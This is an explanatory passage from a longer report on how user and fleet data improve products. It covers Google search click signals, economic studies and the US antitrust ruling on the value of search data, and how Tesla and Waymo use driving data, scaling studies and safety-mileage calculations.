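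Paid raters can't easily fill that gap. Google staff warned in an internal 2018 document that raters could not accurately judge how popular anything was, according to *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023). The warning came from inside Google, although Oard was an expert witness for the government, arguing that Google's side had understated the value of user data.

Recent events are another problem for a model trained on old text. On most days, someone who searches for "nice pictures" wants attractive images. On the day of a terrorist attack in Nice, most people typing this wanted news and photographs from the French city. Google handles this with Instant Glue, which collects users' reactions from the last 24 hours of logs, with a delay of about ten minutes. Here, it removes the usual block of images. A language model trained before the attack would contain no information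 about it, and retraining a large model every ten minutes would be far too expensive.

The older systems are also generally cheaper to run. MUM is expensive and takes time to compute, whereas Navboost only looks up a table. Google kept using Navboost after it launched MUM, and a court opinion quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* confirms that Google still trains Navboost on user data.

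Google also used click data in its newer models. RankEmbed, a deep learning system that can find suitable pages even when they lack some of the query's words, learns from raters' scores and from a share of 70 days of search logs. Search Engine Journal's *The Facts About Google Click Signals, Rankings, And SEO* quotes the court's September 2025 opinion, according to which RankEmbed used a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and gave better results. In the model of loop strength, this is another fall in k. With the worked example's exponent of 0.2, a design that uses a hundredth of the data has to cut the error by 60% to match the earlier results, and RankEmbed exceeded them. A rival with a similar design could manage with far fewer users than Google had needed before, although it would still need some.

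A flywheel can run well and still become less important when a new method needs different data. Google's click loop had been improving search for about 11 years and was still working when BERT arrived. Google kept the market because it had invented BERT and could use it at once. In speech, a company with no voice assistant was first with such a method, 15 years after GOOG-411.

A forecaster who studied only Google's logs in 2017 would have had no warning of this. Lehman predicted it a year later from results outside search. He wrote in the email that deep learning had succeeded on one problem after another that resembled web ranking, and that he could find little reason to think search was an exception.

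## 2017–2025: economists and a court measure what search data are worth

Google's engineers believed that clicks had made its search engine great, but none published a measurement of the effect. From 2017 several groups of economists tried to measure it with logs from Microsoft, Yahoo and a small German search engine. A US court took up the same question in an antitrust case against Google. The studies all found that more data improve search results, usually by less and less as data accumulate. They differ over how much the improvement matters to a rival.

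### Following new queries as they gather clicks

Popular queries get better results than rare ones, but this may be because many of them, like "facebook", are easy to answer, and not because search engines have more data on them. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by following the same queries over time. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and they had browser logs of more than 500 billion searches on two large search engines. They picked about 18,000 queries that had received fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months but between 1,000 and 2,000 over the year.

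Over a new query's first 1,000 clicks, its click-through rate (how often searchers click on a result) rose about two percentage points from around 70% on both engines. A simple comparison of popular and rare queries had shown a difference of about 20 points, so most of that difference is probably because popular queries are easier. On the engine where the researchers could check, about 98% of the clicks went to pages it already had, so the gain came from ranking the right pages higher, not from new web pages.

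A difference of two points may matter more than it seems to. To show how hard such small numbers are to interpret, He and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a newcomer that could reach 60% without any click data. Two or three points would then be 20–30% of the distance between the newcomer and the leaders. They also warned, a year before Google introduced BERT, that a major improvement in algorithms could swamp the advantage of having more data.

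Data from similar queries also help a search engine answer a new one. When somebody first typed "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", both engines gave excellent results because they already had plenty of data from searches for Pasadena, restaurants and Ethiopian food. The researchers grouped queries that led people to similar pages, and found that 1.1 billion different queries expressed only about 118 million different intentions. A thousand searches for related queries predicted a gain of about two points, close to the gain from a thousand clicks on the query itself, although the uncertainty range for related queries was wide, from almost nothing to 4.5 points. Counting unique queries therefore exaggerates how often a search engine gets a truly new request.

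### Knowing who clicked

A click may be more informative if the search engine has data about the user. If someone who has been reading car reviews searches for "jaguar" and clicks on a dealer, the click is evidence of what car enthusiasts want from that query, and the engine can still show results about the animal to everyone else.

In *Data Network Effects* (2019), Schaefer and Sapi looked for this effect in about 80 million Yahoo searches from the summer of 2010. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. They compared queries typed mostly by people with long search histories to those typed by people with short ones. Among queries that started with a 25% success rate and had 10,000 searches in the month, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points when users had long histories and about 4.8 points when they had short ones.

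If that result is right, data on users and data on queries strengthen each other. A company that combines records from several services would learn more from the same click than a rival with only a search engine. But nobody assigned users to queries at random, and frequent searchers may type different kinds of queries. The recorded histories were also short, averaging about 4.8 searches in the long-history group and 2.8 in the short-history group, because the researchers saw only a sample of one month's traffic. They had to assume that this gap reflected a larger one in Yahoo's full records. Schaefer and Sapi also cite an earlier study that found no loss of quality when a search engine kept users' data for less time.

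### One algorithm with twelve amounts of data

He and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would hold the difficulty of a query fixed and vary the data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran that experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz sorted a week of German queries by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 from each of five groups:

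| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Bottom 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Cliqz then answered all 5,000 queries twelve times with the same algorithm and the same index of web pages, but varied the share of its click data from 0.1% to 100%. If ten people had clicked a page after a query, the algorithm used ten clicks with all the data, one with 10% and none with 1%. More than 500 people rated the results for 493 of the queries. They also rated Google's and Bing's results, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

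For the most popular 5% of queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about a fifth of its data, and people liked them about as much as Google's. For the other 95%, which made up 74% of the traffic, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones, so nearly all of the gap between the two companies came from rare queries.

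The experiment shows that data cause better results, which the earlier studies could only infer. It probably understates the effect when data are scarce, because Cliqz kept an algorithm that it had tuned with all its data. But it can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. Google also had a different algorithm and index, and either could matter more for obscure queries. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing, so nobody could repeat the experiment with more data than Cliqz had.

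Klein and colleagues also describe an experiment in China in which a smaller search engine stopped using data from the market leader for its search suggestions. Clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6%.

### Why ten times the data helps so little

The average gains in these studies are small, but search results improve a lot for rare queries, which make up most of Cliqz's traffic. Both findings fit the long tail of search queries, in which a few are extremely common and a huge number are extremely rare. According to Lehman, the chance that Google has seen a query before therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount to that chance.

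Suppose there are a billion possible queries, and each one's popularity is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most popular gets a tenth as many searches as the first. Then the queries ranked 11 to 100 together get about as many searches as those ranked 101 to 1,000, or those ranked 1,001 to 10,000. There are nine such bands between one and a billion, and each gets about a ninth of all searches, or 11%. A query that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many searches to turn up equally often, so ten times the data brings one more band within reach:

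| Searches in the log | Queries with useful data | Share of new searches covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | top 1 million | about 67% |
| 200 million | top 10 million | about 78% |
| 2 billion | top 100 million | about 89% |

The first step up takes 180 million extra searches and the second takes 1.8 billion, but both add 11 points.

Suppose the results satisfy 80% of searchers if the engine has click data for their query and 60% if it doesn't. When the log grows from 200 million searches to 2 billion, satisfaction with the newly covered queries rises from 60% to 80%. Those queries make up only 11% of searches, so average satisfaction rises by just 2.2 percentage points. Researchers who study rare queries would therefore measure a much larger benefit from data than researchers who study the average across all searches.

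Whether a query is rare also depends on the size of the search engine, so one that was rare on Cliqz may have been routine on Bing. On Cliqz, 74% of traffic came from queries averaging at most 1.2 searches a week, or about 60 a year. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* that queries with fewer than 100 searches a year made up only 38.7% of traffic on Bing, which is far bigger.

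The example leaves out learning from related queries, which lets a search engine handle many phrases it has never seen. It also treats data as either useful or absent, but the tenth click on a page still helps, though less than the first.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues first released the most complete attempt to measure the whole loop in 2025. Their study covers both how data improve results and how users respond. To measure how data improve results, they used Bing logs from Microsoft for 43,991 queries that nobody had typed in the previous year, and followed each query for a year.

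Early and late searchers differ. When a news story breaks, the first people to search for it may want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date, which they can do without clicking. The click-through rate would then fall even if the results improved. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in click-through rate that they could trace to a change in the top result.

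They found a nearly logarithmic curve. Each doubling of the searches for a query raised the share of people who clicked on the top result by about half a percentage point. This curve is close to the earlier findings. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches adds 1.5 points, compared with about 2 in He and colleagues' data. Going from 1 to 5,000 adds 6.1 points, compared with 3 to 5 in the published version of Schaefer and Sapi's study.

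If Bing had access to Google's data, its average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In the model of loop strength, counting every search without a click on the top result as an error gives a b of about 0.01, so the loop would run away only if a were above 100. This understates b, because many searches could never end in such a click, but even a far larger b would leave search well below the threshold.

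The second part, an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, tested whether better results attract people. The researchers paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks. For one group, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share of the group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points.

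Google had seen something similar in 2020, when it deliberately made its search results worse for about three months. The loss of quality was about twice what would result from dropping Wikipedia from its index. Search revenue fell by less than 1%. Pandu Nayak, the Google engineer, testified that a much larger decline in quality might have driven away many more users.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated the two halves together. If Google had to share its click data with Bing, Google's share of US desktop searches would stay at 88.9%. In other simulated changes to the market, such as making Bing the default, the loop added only about 1% to the effect. So if a policy moved ten points of market share to Bing, better results from the extra data would bring in roughly another tenth of a point.

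Familiarity mattered much more. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% chose Bing. But 58% accepted $10 to try it for two weeks, and a third of those kept it when they were free to switch back. In their model, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort.

The researchers call the data part of their study more speculative than the rest. They fitted the curve to new queries and had to extend it to very popular ones. They didn't test phones, where Google's lead in traffic is larger. How strongly users respond to quality is also uncertain, although data sharing had only a minor effect even with the strongest response their results allow. Most importantly, they asked what Google's data would do for Bing, which already has a lot of data. On a logarithmic curve, a company as small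 as Cliqz would gain much more from the same data, because its total would double many more times.

### A shopping search engine trained without its traffic

The studies so far used data from 2010 to 2023, and most of the systems they covered were older than today's language models. A newer test comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where a customer can upload a photo of a shirt and ask for shorts to match. *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads the photo and the request and directly generates the codes of suitable products.

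They trained it on about 70 million examples. Sixty million were artificial requests that a pipeline generated from known relations between products, and ten million were real searches that the pipeline had cleaned up. Leaving out the real searches lowered the share of results that an AI judge rated excellent from 49.03% to 48.25%, a loss of 0.78 points. Their tests with smaller data sets suggest that removing a seventh of the examples at random would have lowered it by up to about half a point, so a real search was worth somewhat more than an artificial one.

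Improving the training method had a far bigger effect. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and learns from their scores, added 5.97 points.

A newcomer with no shoppers would have lost more than 0.78 points, because even the version trained without real searches depended on Taobao's customers. Its artificial examples drew partly on which products occur together in the site's records, and an earlier stage of training included predicting how shoppers behave. The test also covered shopping, where a catalogue describes every product, so the result may not apply to web search, where much of the difficulty is deciding which pages to trust.

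### What the court found about scale

The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2020, mainly over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly because the contracts had kept rivals from getting enough searches to improve. The court called this denying rivals scale.

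Americans entered nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on phones. An economist testifying for the government compared 3.7 million different phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Work by He and colleagues on related queries suggests that many of the phrases missing from Bing were rewordings of ones it had seen, so the 93% figure overstates how often Bing would have no relevant data.

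The court found that Navboost's 13 months of data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's, so Google was collecting data about 16 times as fast. That is four doublings, which would add about two points to the click-through rate at half a point per doubling. The court's huge ratio is therefore compatible with the small gain that Allcott and colleagues found, because quality rises with the logarithm of the amount of data.

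In reply, Google pointed out that its newer ranking systems needed only about a billion examples, compared with up to a trillion for the older ones, and that Neeva, a small search engine, had used machine learning to correct spelling without relying entirely on users' searches. It also argued that how a company uses its data matters more than how much it has, and that rivals had fallen behind because they lacked Google's foresight and drive to innovate.

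Bing's record supports both sides. On desktop computers, its results were about as good as Google's, even though it had much less data. Google could take this as proof that a rival doesn't need equal scale. The court concluded instead that Bing caught up on desktop because it was the default on Microsoft's own browser, which gave it enough searches, and that it remained behind on phones because it had no such source there. Microsoft had also spent about $100 billion on search over two decades, and the court accepted that it had failed to anticipate the move to phones. The companies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't separate the effect of data from the effects of money and strategy.

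The court accepted that returns to more data diminish, but said nobody had established where that begins. It treated the fact that Google still paid to store 18 months of users' data as evidence of the data's value. This shows that the last months of data are worth more than they cost to store, but not that they are worth a lot, because storage is cheap for a company of Google's size.

The court also described a longer loop than the one from clicks to better results. More users attract advertisers, whose spending pays for the contracts that bring in more users. Google spent $26.3 billion on those contracts in 2021, about four times all its other search costs combined. This loop works even if nobody notices better results, so it could keep Google on top even though users respond as weakly to quality as Allcott and colleagues found. But it is a feedback loop of money, and the data Google gains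 from it are partly a by-product.

### An order to share, under appeal

In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out the remedies. Google has to give qualified competitors some of its index data and some of its records of how users interact with results. They can also buy search results and advertisements from Google while they build their own systems. Google doesn't have to share its advertising data, sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default search engine, but it can no longer make those deals exclusive. The judgment lasts six years.

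The judge ordered Google to share less data than the government had asked for, so that the remedy would fit what Google had done wrong. Allcott and colleagues simulated whether sharing data would change market shares. The court also wanted to take away some of what Google had gained by breaking the law, which sharing could do even if hardly anyone switched to Bing.

In 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app so that Google could not carry its dominance in search over to chatbots. The court noted that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to get information they had previously looked up in a search engine.

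Both sides appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The enforcers want to keep the ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides want a quick decision and have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

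Meanwhile, Google and the Justice Department are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's complaint that the department's demands go beyond what the judge intended. If the data-sharing requirement survives the appeal, economists could compare a rival's search results before and after it receives Google's data, which would test the data's value far better than any simulation.

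### Three models of data feedback

Economists have also used formal models to study when a lead from these loops lasts. Hagiu and Wright model competing firms whose products improve as they serve customers, a process they call data-enabled learning. When a firm uses what it learns from some customers to improve the product for others, as Google does with clicks, it attracts new users. Learning a single customer's habits, as a thermostat does, only gives that customer a reason to stay.

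In this model, extra data give the leader little advantage once its rival has also reached the flat part of the learning curve. Cliqz had reached that part for popular queries but not for rare ones.

Prüfer and Schottmüller's 2021 model, which Klein and colleagues summarise, predicts a more permanent lead. (Prüfer also co-wrote the Cliqz study.) In the model, a firm with more information about users can improve its product more cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement costs a small firm $10 million and the leader $4 million. If the small firm makes the improvement first, the leader copies it for $4 million and wins back its customers before the small firm has recovered its money. Investors expect this, so they don't fund the small firm.

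The market therefore tips towards monopoly, and without competition the leader has less reason to improve. On this account, a strong data advantage slows progress. If the advantage is strong enough, sharing the data would restore competition. But few people in the experiment with Bing's users seemed to switch in response to quality, which casts doubt on one step of the argument.

Farboodi and Veldkamp ask whether data could keep an economy growing. In their model, firms use data to predict things, such as what customers will want, and better predictions make them more productive. But these gains are limited because no prediction can be better than perfect. Suppose the average squared error of a forecast is 4 + 100/n, where n is the number of observations and 4 is the part that nobody can predict. Ten observations give an error of 14, a hundred give 5, and a thousand give 4.1. Any further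 data could reduce the error by at most another 0.1.

Data can therefore make a firm much more productive for a while, but can't sustain growth on their own, just as a manufacturer can't grow forever by buying more of the same machines. Lasting growth needs something else, such as new technology. The argument assumes that data are useful only for prediction. If a company could use its data to invent better methods, the limit would not apply in the same way.

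### A lead can last while progress slows

A search engine can stay ahead for decades without improving faster than its rival. On a logarithmic curve, the gap between two companies depends only on the ratio of their data. If the leader always gets nine times as many searches as its rival, it is a little over three doublings ahead. At half a point per doubling, its click-through rate is about 1.6 points higher in both the first year and the twentieth.

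Over the same period, the leader's progress slows. With steady traffic, it doubles its data between the end of year 1 and the end of year 2, which adds half a point. The next half point takes until year 4, and the one after that until year 8. If the leader keeps only the last 13 months of data, as Navboost does, its dataset stops growing. Its results then improve only if its traffic grows or its engineers find better methods, but it stays just as far ahead of a rival that uses the same methods.

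Google's long dominance is therefore weak evidence about how fast a data flywheel improves a product. To tell whether a loop is accelerating, a forecaster has to measure how quickly the leader's product is improving, because the leader's market share could stay at 90% whether progress is speeding up or has almost stopped.

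## 2009–2026: self-driving cars learn from their fleets

The web search company with the most users stayed ahead for decades, but in self-driving cars, Waymo launched a driverless service before Tesla, which had by far the most cars on the road. Tesla has collected data from its customers' cars since at least 2015, but it didn't run taxis without a safety monitor until January 2026. Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and spent years with a small test fleet and paid drivers. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

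Translation companies had been able to start from public data, but neither of these companies could. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that language models could learn from a huge existing stock of text, while no comparable stock exists for robots. To record a car handling a difficult junction, somebody has to drive a car with sensors through it.

### Customers' cars and a test fleet

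Tesla's customers do this driving at their own expense. In October 2015, a reporter asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, how the company's Autopilot differed from other driver-assistance systems. Musk answered, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fortune, 2015). At Autonomy Day, a presentation for investors in April 2019, Musk said that Google has a huge advantage in search because people use it. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) also reported that Tesla's neural network learns from driving both when Autopilot is on and when it is off.

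A Tesla can supply data even if its owner never turns Autopilot on. This let Tesla collect data before its software was any good, but it also weakens the last step of the flywheel, in which better software brings in more data. The amount of data depends on how many cars Tesla sells and how far people drive them, and people choose a car for many reasons besides its software. In the model of loop strength, the users' response to quality, a, may have been close to zero for years even as Tesla kept collecting data.

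Waymo's early miles were commissioned data, because the company employed the drivers. Its deployment data came later, from carrying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The logs from these cars contain no driver's corrections, so when a car hesitates at a junction, Waymo has to work out what it should have done. When a Tesla owner takes over from Autopilot, the log can show both what the software was doing and how the owner corrected it.

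### The fleet loop, step by step

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, described its loop in technical talks in 2019 and 2021. Tesla calls it the data engine, and it works roughly like this:

1. Engineers write triggers, which are conditions that make a car save a short clip. By 2021 they had 221 of them, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.
2. Tesla sends a new network to customers' cars in shadow mode. The network makes predictions but doesn't control the car, and the car logs cases where the predictions disagree with what the driver does or what happens next.
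3. Tesla labels the clips that the cars send back, using human annotators, radar readings and very large networks that would be too slow to run in a car.
4. Engineers turn the wrong predictions into tests for later versions, and add similar examples to the training data.
5. They retrain the network, test it and put it back into shadow mode, until it is accurate enough.
6. Tesla releases the new version to customers over the air, and the cars start looking for its mistakes.

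Karpathy's example in 2019 was a car cutting in from the next lane. As *Sure about that?*, a forum discussion of the talk, explains, the network constantly predicts whether a nearby car is about to do this. About three seconds later, a program checks whether it did, so no human has to label the clip. The result is a far better signal than a star rating on a translation, since it arrives within seconds and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Drivers also act as labellers, as one viewer remarked in kiddz's *Tesla Live Stream*, an online discussion of the event.

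Other scenes need a person to label them. Dynamically Typed suggested a 222nd trigger for traffic lights that are switched off and riding on the back of a truck. A network trained to recognize traffic lights might detect several of them moving down the road. The driver would carry on behind the truck, so Tesla could tell that something was wrong but not what the objects were.

Tesla went through the shadow-mode loop seven times for the first release of a new camera-based Autopilot system in 2021. The resulting dataset took up 1.5 petabytes and had six billion labelled objects in one million ten-second clips, or only about 2,800 hours of video. A person driving an hour a day would drive that many hours in under eight years, but would never encounter as many unusual situations. Tesla's fleet was useful mainly because engineers could search it for the scenes they lacked.

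Karpathy hoped to automate most of this work, so that the networks would keep improving by themselves as data came in. The plan was called Operation Vacation because, as Electrek explained, his team could then almost sit back. But in the version described in 2021, people still wrote the triggers and did some of the labelling, so their pace limited how fast the networks could improve from the fleet's examples.

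### Why miles are a poor measure of data

Most of the miles self-driving cars cover are uneventful, though companies like to announce how many they have driven. Waymo's researchers acknowledge that most of their training data is less interesting driving, such as going straight ahead.

Suppose a police officer directs traffic by hand once in every 50,000 miles (all numbers here are invented). A test fleet that drives 5 million miles and records everything gets 100 clips of such officers. A customer fleet that drives 5 billion miles passes 100,000 of them, but if the trigger that selects clips to upload recognises only one in 500, the company gets 200 clips. The customer fleet has then driven a thousand times as far for only twice as many clips. Even that advantage can disappear if the test fleet's managers send drivers to roadworks and football matches, where officers are common.

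Additional scenes also help less once a model has learned the common ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained driving models on growing numbers of recorded scenes and tested them in a simulator. Models that copied the recorded drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Models that learned by trial and error inside the simulator had nearly stopped improving by 10,000. A company with larger models would probably reach its plateau later, but it would still need new kinds of scenes more than additional miles.

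### Waymo's scaling study

The most detailed public evidence on how data improve driving comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles. The data came from nearly six million trips, cut into 30-second segments and filtered to remove duplicates and keep interesting, varied examples. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). At that rate, they cover the study's 5.6 million miles in about ten days.

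The model works much like a language model, but it predicts small movements instead of words. It receives five seconds of traffic and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users together, including Waymo's own car. The researchers trained 84 versions, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, using seven amounts of computation. Prediction error fell roughly as a power of the computation, the same kind of curve that Baidu found in speech and translation.

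The researchers also found that, as the amount of computation C increases, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents don't measure how steeply error falls with data, so they can't be used as b in the model of loop strength.

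For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed many more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that collecting data may therefore matter more in driving than in language, although better ways of choosing examples might also help. A small model can also run quickly inside a car.

A model that predicts better doesn't necessarily drive better, so the researchers also tested their models' driving in a simulator. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered much more or much less of its route than the human driver had. Models trained with more computation failed less often.

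The curves flattened slightly at the top, as if some error would remain however large the model became. The researchers mainly suspected the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions they gave the model, though some of the flattening may be because nobody can perfectly predict what a pedestrian will do. They also hadn't tested a wide enough range of amounts of compute to say whether driving failures follow a reliable law.

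The most important detail for the flywheel is that all of the study's data came from safety drivers. To keep the quality high, the researchers excluded every mile that the software had driven, even in part. The study therefore shows that data from hired drivers improve driving, but it provides no evidence that data from Waymo's passenger trips do.

Another of its experiments gives some reason to think they could. The researchers trained a model only on the movements of road users around Waymo's car, leaving out the car's own. The model could still predict how the safety driver would drive, and ten of these observed miles were worth two or three miles of a safety driver's demonstration. Driverless cars are also surrounded by human drivers. At the same ratio, 3.9 million driverless miles a week would be worth roughly a million miles of driving by paid safety drivers. Nobody has tested this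 on logs from driverless cars, and in the experiment both kinds of data came from the same trips.

### Replay, simulation and an automatic critic

Simulation lets a company get more out of each recording. The simplest method is replay, in which new software drives through a recorded scene while everyone else does exactly what they did in the recording. Suppose a car cut in front of a Waymo and the safety driver swerved. If the new software brakes instead, the recorded car behind won't slow down, because its driver never saw brake lights. The replay would then show a crash that a real driver might have avoided.

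In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react to what the self-driving car does. Engineers can also make the gap smaller or the road wetter, and turn one dangerous moment into thousands of practice runs. This reduces the number of rare events that a fleet has to encounter on the road. But the simulated drivers have to behave like real ones. In Baniodeh and colleagues' simulator they learned to do so by imitation, so a simulator still needs good recordings. Tesla's engineers emphasized the limits of simulation at Autonomy Day, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019). That argument favored Tesla, which had far more cars than its rivals.

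Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes how the company now uses its driverless miles. An AI system called the Critic checks millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles for bad driving, from illegal or dangerous manoeuvres to uncomfortable braking, and leaves the hardest cases to engineers. According to the post, without the Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework", the same danger Google's speech researchers faced when their recogniser labelled its own training data. But Waymo also built the Critic, so it may miss some of the same mistakes as the driving software.

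Public data may also have entered driving through vision-language models, which connect pictures with text and usually learn from the web. Waymo uses them to interpret scenes such as a police officer giving hand signals after a collision. A company with such a model may need fewer clips of police officers, much as BERT reduced Google's need for clicks.

The lessons are Waymo's own account of why its choices were right. The post does not compare the system with and without data from its driverless miles, so it describes a feedback loop without measuring it.

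### How many miles prove that a car is safe

When Google tests a new ranking formula on its users, the worst outcome is some wasted clicks. A car company has to be confident that its cars are safe before it removes the driver, and deaths are so rare per mile that collecting enough evidence takes a very long time.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how long in a 2016 report for RAND, a research organisation. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, or 0.0000000109 for human drivers. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

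(1 − p)^n

To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, the fleet must drive so far that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take five billion miles.

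Less serious crashes happen more often, so companies can learn about them sooner. The table applies the same formula to three outcomes. The death rate is Kalra and Paddock's national figure, and the other two are crash rates that Waymo uses for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time at Waymo's pace, spring 2026 | Time at Tesla's best weekly pace, October 2026 |
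|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 70 weeks | about 9 years |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | under 2 days | 10 days |

The website Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and notes that 67 million miles would be enough for 50% confidence. The formula also assumes that every mile is alike and that the software doesn't change. Strictly speaking, a major update restarts the count of miles, so a company that improves its software every few weeks may never drive enough miles to prove that any one version is safe.

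Waymo opened in Phoenix without waiting for this proof, having driven a tiny fraction of 275 million miles. It says that it judges whether a system is ready with a "safety case", a structured argument drawing on several kinds of evidence. By the end of June 2026, nearly six years after launch, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data hub, which is about the scale that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. The delay that safety adds therefore depends partly on how much evidence a company chooses to gather before it launches, a choice that translation and speech companies hardly had to make.

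### When driving reached ignition

The stages came in a different order at the two companies:

| Stage | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | By October 2015, from customers' cars | 2009, from a test fleet |
| Public account of fleet data in training | Method in 2019, dataset in 2021 | Safety drivers' data in 2025, the Critic's review of driverless miles in 2026 |
| Networks trained end to end | Gradual move from 2020, full switch in 2024 | Fewer, larger networks, but with a separate safety check |
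| First public service with nobody at the wheel | January 2026 | 2020 |
| Wide service | Not yet by December 2026 | About 2025 |

In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, without hand-written rules for each situation. Tesla moved towards this in stages. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) reported that Tesla was replacing hand-written code with neural networks one function at a time. In early 2024, customers received an end-to-end version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which a driver must supervise. The switch made the fleet more valuable, since a network can learn from how customers steer and brake as well as from labelled objects.

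Waymo has also combined many small networks into a few large ones, but it rejects a pure end-to-end design. A separate system checks whether every path its driving software proposes obeys traffic laws and the laws of physics.

The best date for Tesla's ignition is 2021, about six years after it began collecting data. By then Tesla had described a released system whose training data came from seven rounds of the fleet loop, and that data very likely provided a substantial share of the improvement. Tesla never published a comparison with a system trained without its customers' data, so a stricter standard of evidence might not support this date. The date also applies only to driver assistance. Tesla needed roughly another four and a half years to run taxis without a monitor, long after Musk had first predicted full autonomy.

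Waymo has no documented ignition date. Its 2026 post describes a loop that runs on driverless miles, but doesn't quantify how much it improves the driving. By the definition used here, Waymo launched the first of these two driverless services without having reached ignition, using mostly data it had paid for.

### Where the two services stood in late 2026

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 4,000 (October) | More than 1,300 (December) |
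| Where | 15 US metropolitan areas | Mostly Texas and Florida |
| Driverless miles in a week | 3.9 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week, October) |
| Total miles covered by safety data | 271.3 million (to June) | About 3.1 million (to 18 October) |

Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In October 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and will use some of the $5 billion it recently borrowed to buy them (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

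Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September, its busiest month there. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles. Those empty miles are bad for business, but the cars record the road just as well without passengers.

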